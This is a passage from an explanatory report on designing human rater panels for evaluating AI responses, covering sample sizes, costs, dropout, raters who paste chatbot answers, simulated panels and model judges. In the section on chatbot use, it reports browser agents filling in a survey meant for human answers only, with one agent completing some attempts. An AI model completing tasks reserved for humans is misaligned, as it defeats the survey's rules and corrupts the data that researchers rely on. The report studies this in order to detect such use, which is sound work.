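These calculations treated ratings of different items as independent, although the same people usually judge many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tracked who gave each rating. They repeatedly sampled real datasets and tried to distinguish a model that matched human ratings from a copy with 30% of its answers altered at random. On a dataset of toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to detect the difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 once they accounted for the same people judging whole batches of comments. The best number of raters per item ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the dataset and the measure.

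Other work supports labelling more items rather than collecting more labels per item. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used datasets of labelled emotions, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on a few at all 15 budget levels tested, and the difference was significant at 14 of them. A second additional label on the same item improved predictions of the panel's votes only about a third as much as the first. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, when people choose between two options, labelling new items can be better than repeating labels if the budget is large.

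Much of the disagreement comes from what each study wants to estimate. The uncertainty in a model's average approval has three parts:

variance = item variance / items + rater variance / raters + remaining variance / ratings

Suppose the three variances are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.20. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when about half the answers are yes. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 ratings.

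| Items | Ratings per item | Different raters | Standard error of average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 25 | 50 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.035 |

Rating more items gives a better estimate of the average, as long as more than a handful of people do the rating. But with only one rating per item, you can't tell which items raters disagree on. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains how to estimate the relevant variances from a pilot and then choose the numbers of items and raters.

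By the same arithmetic, a trial of panel design needs only a few hundred raters. Suppose 400 raters, half from each camp, all judge the same 20 contested responses. Each measure applies to half the raters in each camp, so every comparison uses all 400 people, with 100 from each camp under the measure and 100 without it. The margin of error on a change in the gap is about 20 points for a single response but about 5.5 points when averaged over all 20, or somewhat more because of the discussion groups.

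The result would apply only to those 20 responses, so it would be better to give different raters different sets of responses. The trial would also estimate the effects of combinations less precisely. For example, confidentiality may matter only after a discussion, but the margin on the difference between its effects with and without discussion would be twice as wide, about 11 points.

### Cost, fatigue and dropout

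If raters spend three minutes on each response in the first round and one minute in the second, the 400-person trial takes a little over two hours per person. A session a week later adds about 20 minutes. At $15 an hour, pay for the roughly 1,000 hours of work comes to about $15,000, plus the platform's fees and the cost of expert checks on the items.

Two hours is long enough for raters to tire. *Artificial Hivemind* limited its sessions to 15 scored responses or 20 comparisons. A developer can split the work over two days and show the items in a different order to each rater, then check whether accuracy on the items with known answers falls towards the end of a session.

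Dropout can make discussion appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose raters average 70% accuracy with or without discussion, but a fifth of those assigned to discussion leave because they dislike waiting for partners. If those who leave average 50%, those who remain will average 75%, and discussion will seem to have added five points. The developer can guard against this by assigning raters to discussion or no discussion only after the first round, and by keeping everyone in the analysis. As a simple check, the developer can count each missing second rating as unchanged from the first and see whether the conclusion still holds.

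### Raters who let a chatbot answer

A rater can paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The panel is then partly measuring what a model prefers.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey on drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (4 of 50) as likely chatbot users, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Because the Prolific sample was small, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot. They also looked only for help with written answers, so the rate among raters who mostly click on scores could be higher or lower.

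The main sign of chatbot use was copying and pasting. The researchers flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every written question, and people who admitted using AI. Odd questions also helped. When asked for the shape of a red ball, suspected chatbot users mostly answered "sphere" or "spherical", while others tended to write "round" or "circle".

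Fast completion was a poor sign of chatbot use. Suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be chance. Many researchers expect chatbot users to be faster. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot-written answers, and nearly two-thirds of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. A minimum time per item will catch careless raters but may miss those who use a chatbot.

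Preventing chatbot use is harder than detecting it. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the share flagged fell from 8% to zero, but the drop could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the answers were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

Browser agents, which can fill in a whole survey on their own, are a newer problem. Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026. When the survey asked for human answers only, Claude and Gemini refused every time. Perplexity completed 7 of 30 attempts, but each time it chose the option saying it couldn't guarantee not to use AI. People who set out to cheat could give an agent more detailed instructions or choose a less honest one.

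Even a few raters who use chatbots can distort the results. If 8% of raters submit the answer of a chatbot that always picks Response A, and the others are evenly divided, A gets 54% of the votes. That four-point shift is about the size of the effect a trial would be designed to detect. Chatbot use may also vary between versions of the panel, since raters have to defend their choices in a live discussion but not when they work alone. The developer should set the rules for excluding people before the trial, tell raters that it records pasting, and report the results with and without the people it flags.

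### Simulated panels

The evidence is against using language models to simulate how a real panel would divide or change its mind, although simulating the whole panel would cost far less.

Jang and her co-authors asked 640 simulated Koreans eight questions from national surveys. In the average demographic group, the share choosing a given answer differed from the real figure by 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one group of real people favoured an answer more than another did, the simulation got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times. Individual differences also mostly disappeared. With the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people.

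Discussion didn't correct these errors. In the simulation of the Shin-Kori poll, the panels simulated by all six models ended with a majority for stopping construction, whereas the real panel favoured finishing the reactors. The simulated panellists were also less likely to change sides when an argument came from another participant than when the same argument had no named source. The simulated discussions were much shorter than the real three-day session and had no experts or moderators, so they didn't fully test what a simulation could do. But they were closer to the brief discussions that a rater panel could manage.

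Simulated groups also start out too similar. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports on 1,980 discussions among five AI agents, whose views were about a third as diverse as those in human citizens' assemblies. People's views drew closer together during deliberation, while the agents' views spread out.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a different fault. Groups of models replayed 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, and they overstated how far people had agreed. This would be a serious fault in a test of panel design, because discussion in a simulated trial could appear to settle disputes that real raters would leave open.

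### Model judges on divisive items

The usual evidence that language models can serve as judges is that they agree with the human majority. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions with no clear majority answer, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but were much more likely to favour one side when they judged two short responses that argued opposite sides, even though the instructions allowed a tie.

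The judges also gave weight to reasoning and presentation and may have picked the better-written argument, so this isn't simply political or moral bias. A human rater might do the same, but a panel of people would probably split on such an item, and the developer would see that the question was contested. A single model's verdict doesn't show this. Newer models may behave differently from the ones in the study.

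Adding more model judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of 32 judges have a correlation of 0.5, the judges together provide about as much information as two independent judges, according to the design-effect formula. Human raters can share errors too, but a developer can deliberately recruit people from opposing camps.

Models are more useful for reducing the number of human ratings than for replacing them all. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a model's scores can reduce the number needed even when they predict human scores only modestly. If the model's scores explain 30% of the variation in human scores, and the model has scored a very large number of items, combining its scores with about 70 human ratings can give as precise an average as 100 human ratings alone. The method assumes that the human ratings are reliable, so it can't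 correct for a badly designed panel.

Disagreement between models can also show where human effort is most needed. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions using an early set of rules. Experts then labelled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed and explained their choices, and a model rewrote the rules accordingly. With the new rules, models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with rules that two experts had spent six months refining. A developer could use the same method to find unclear guidelines before a trial. The human panel should still spot-check items on which the models agree.
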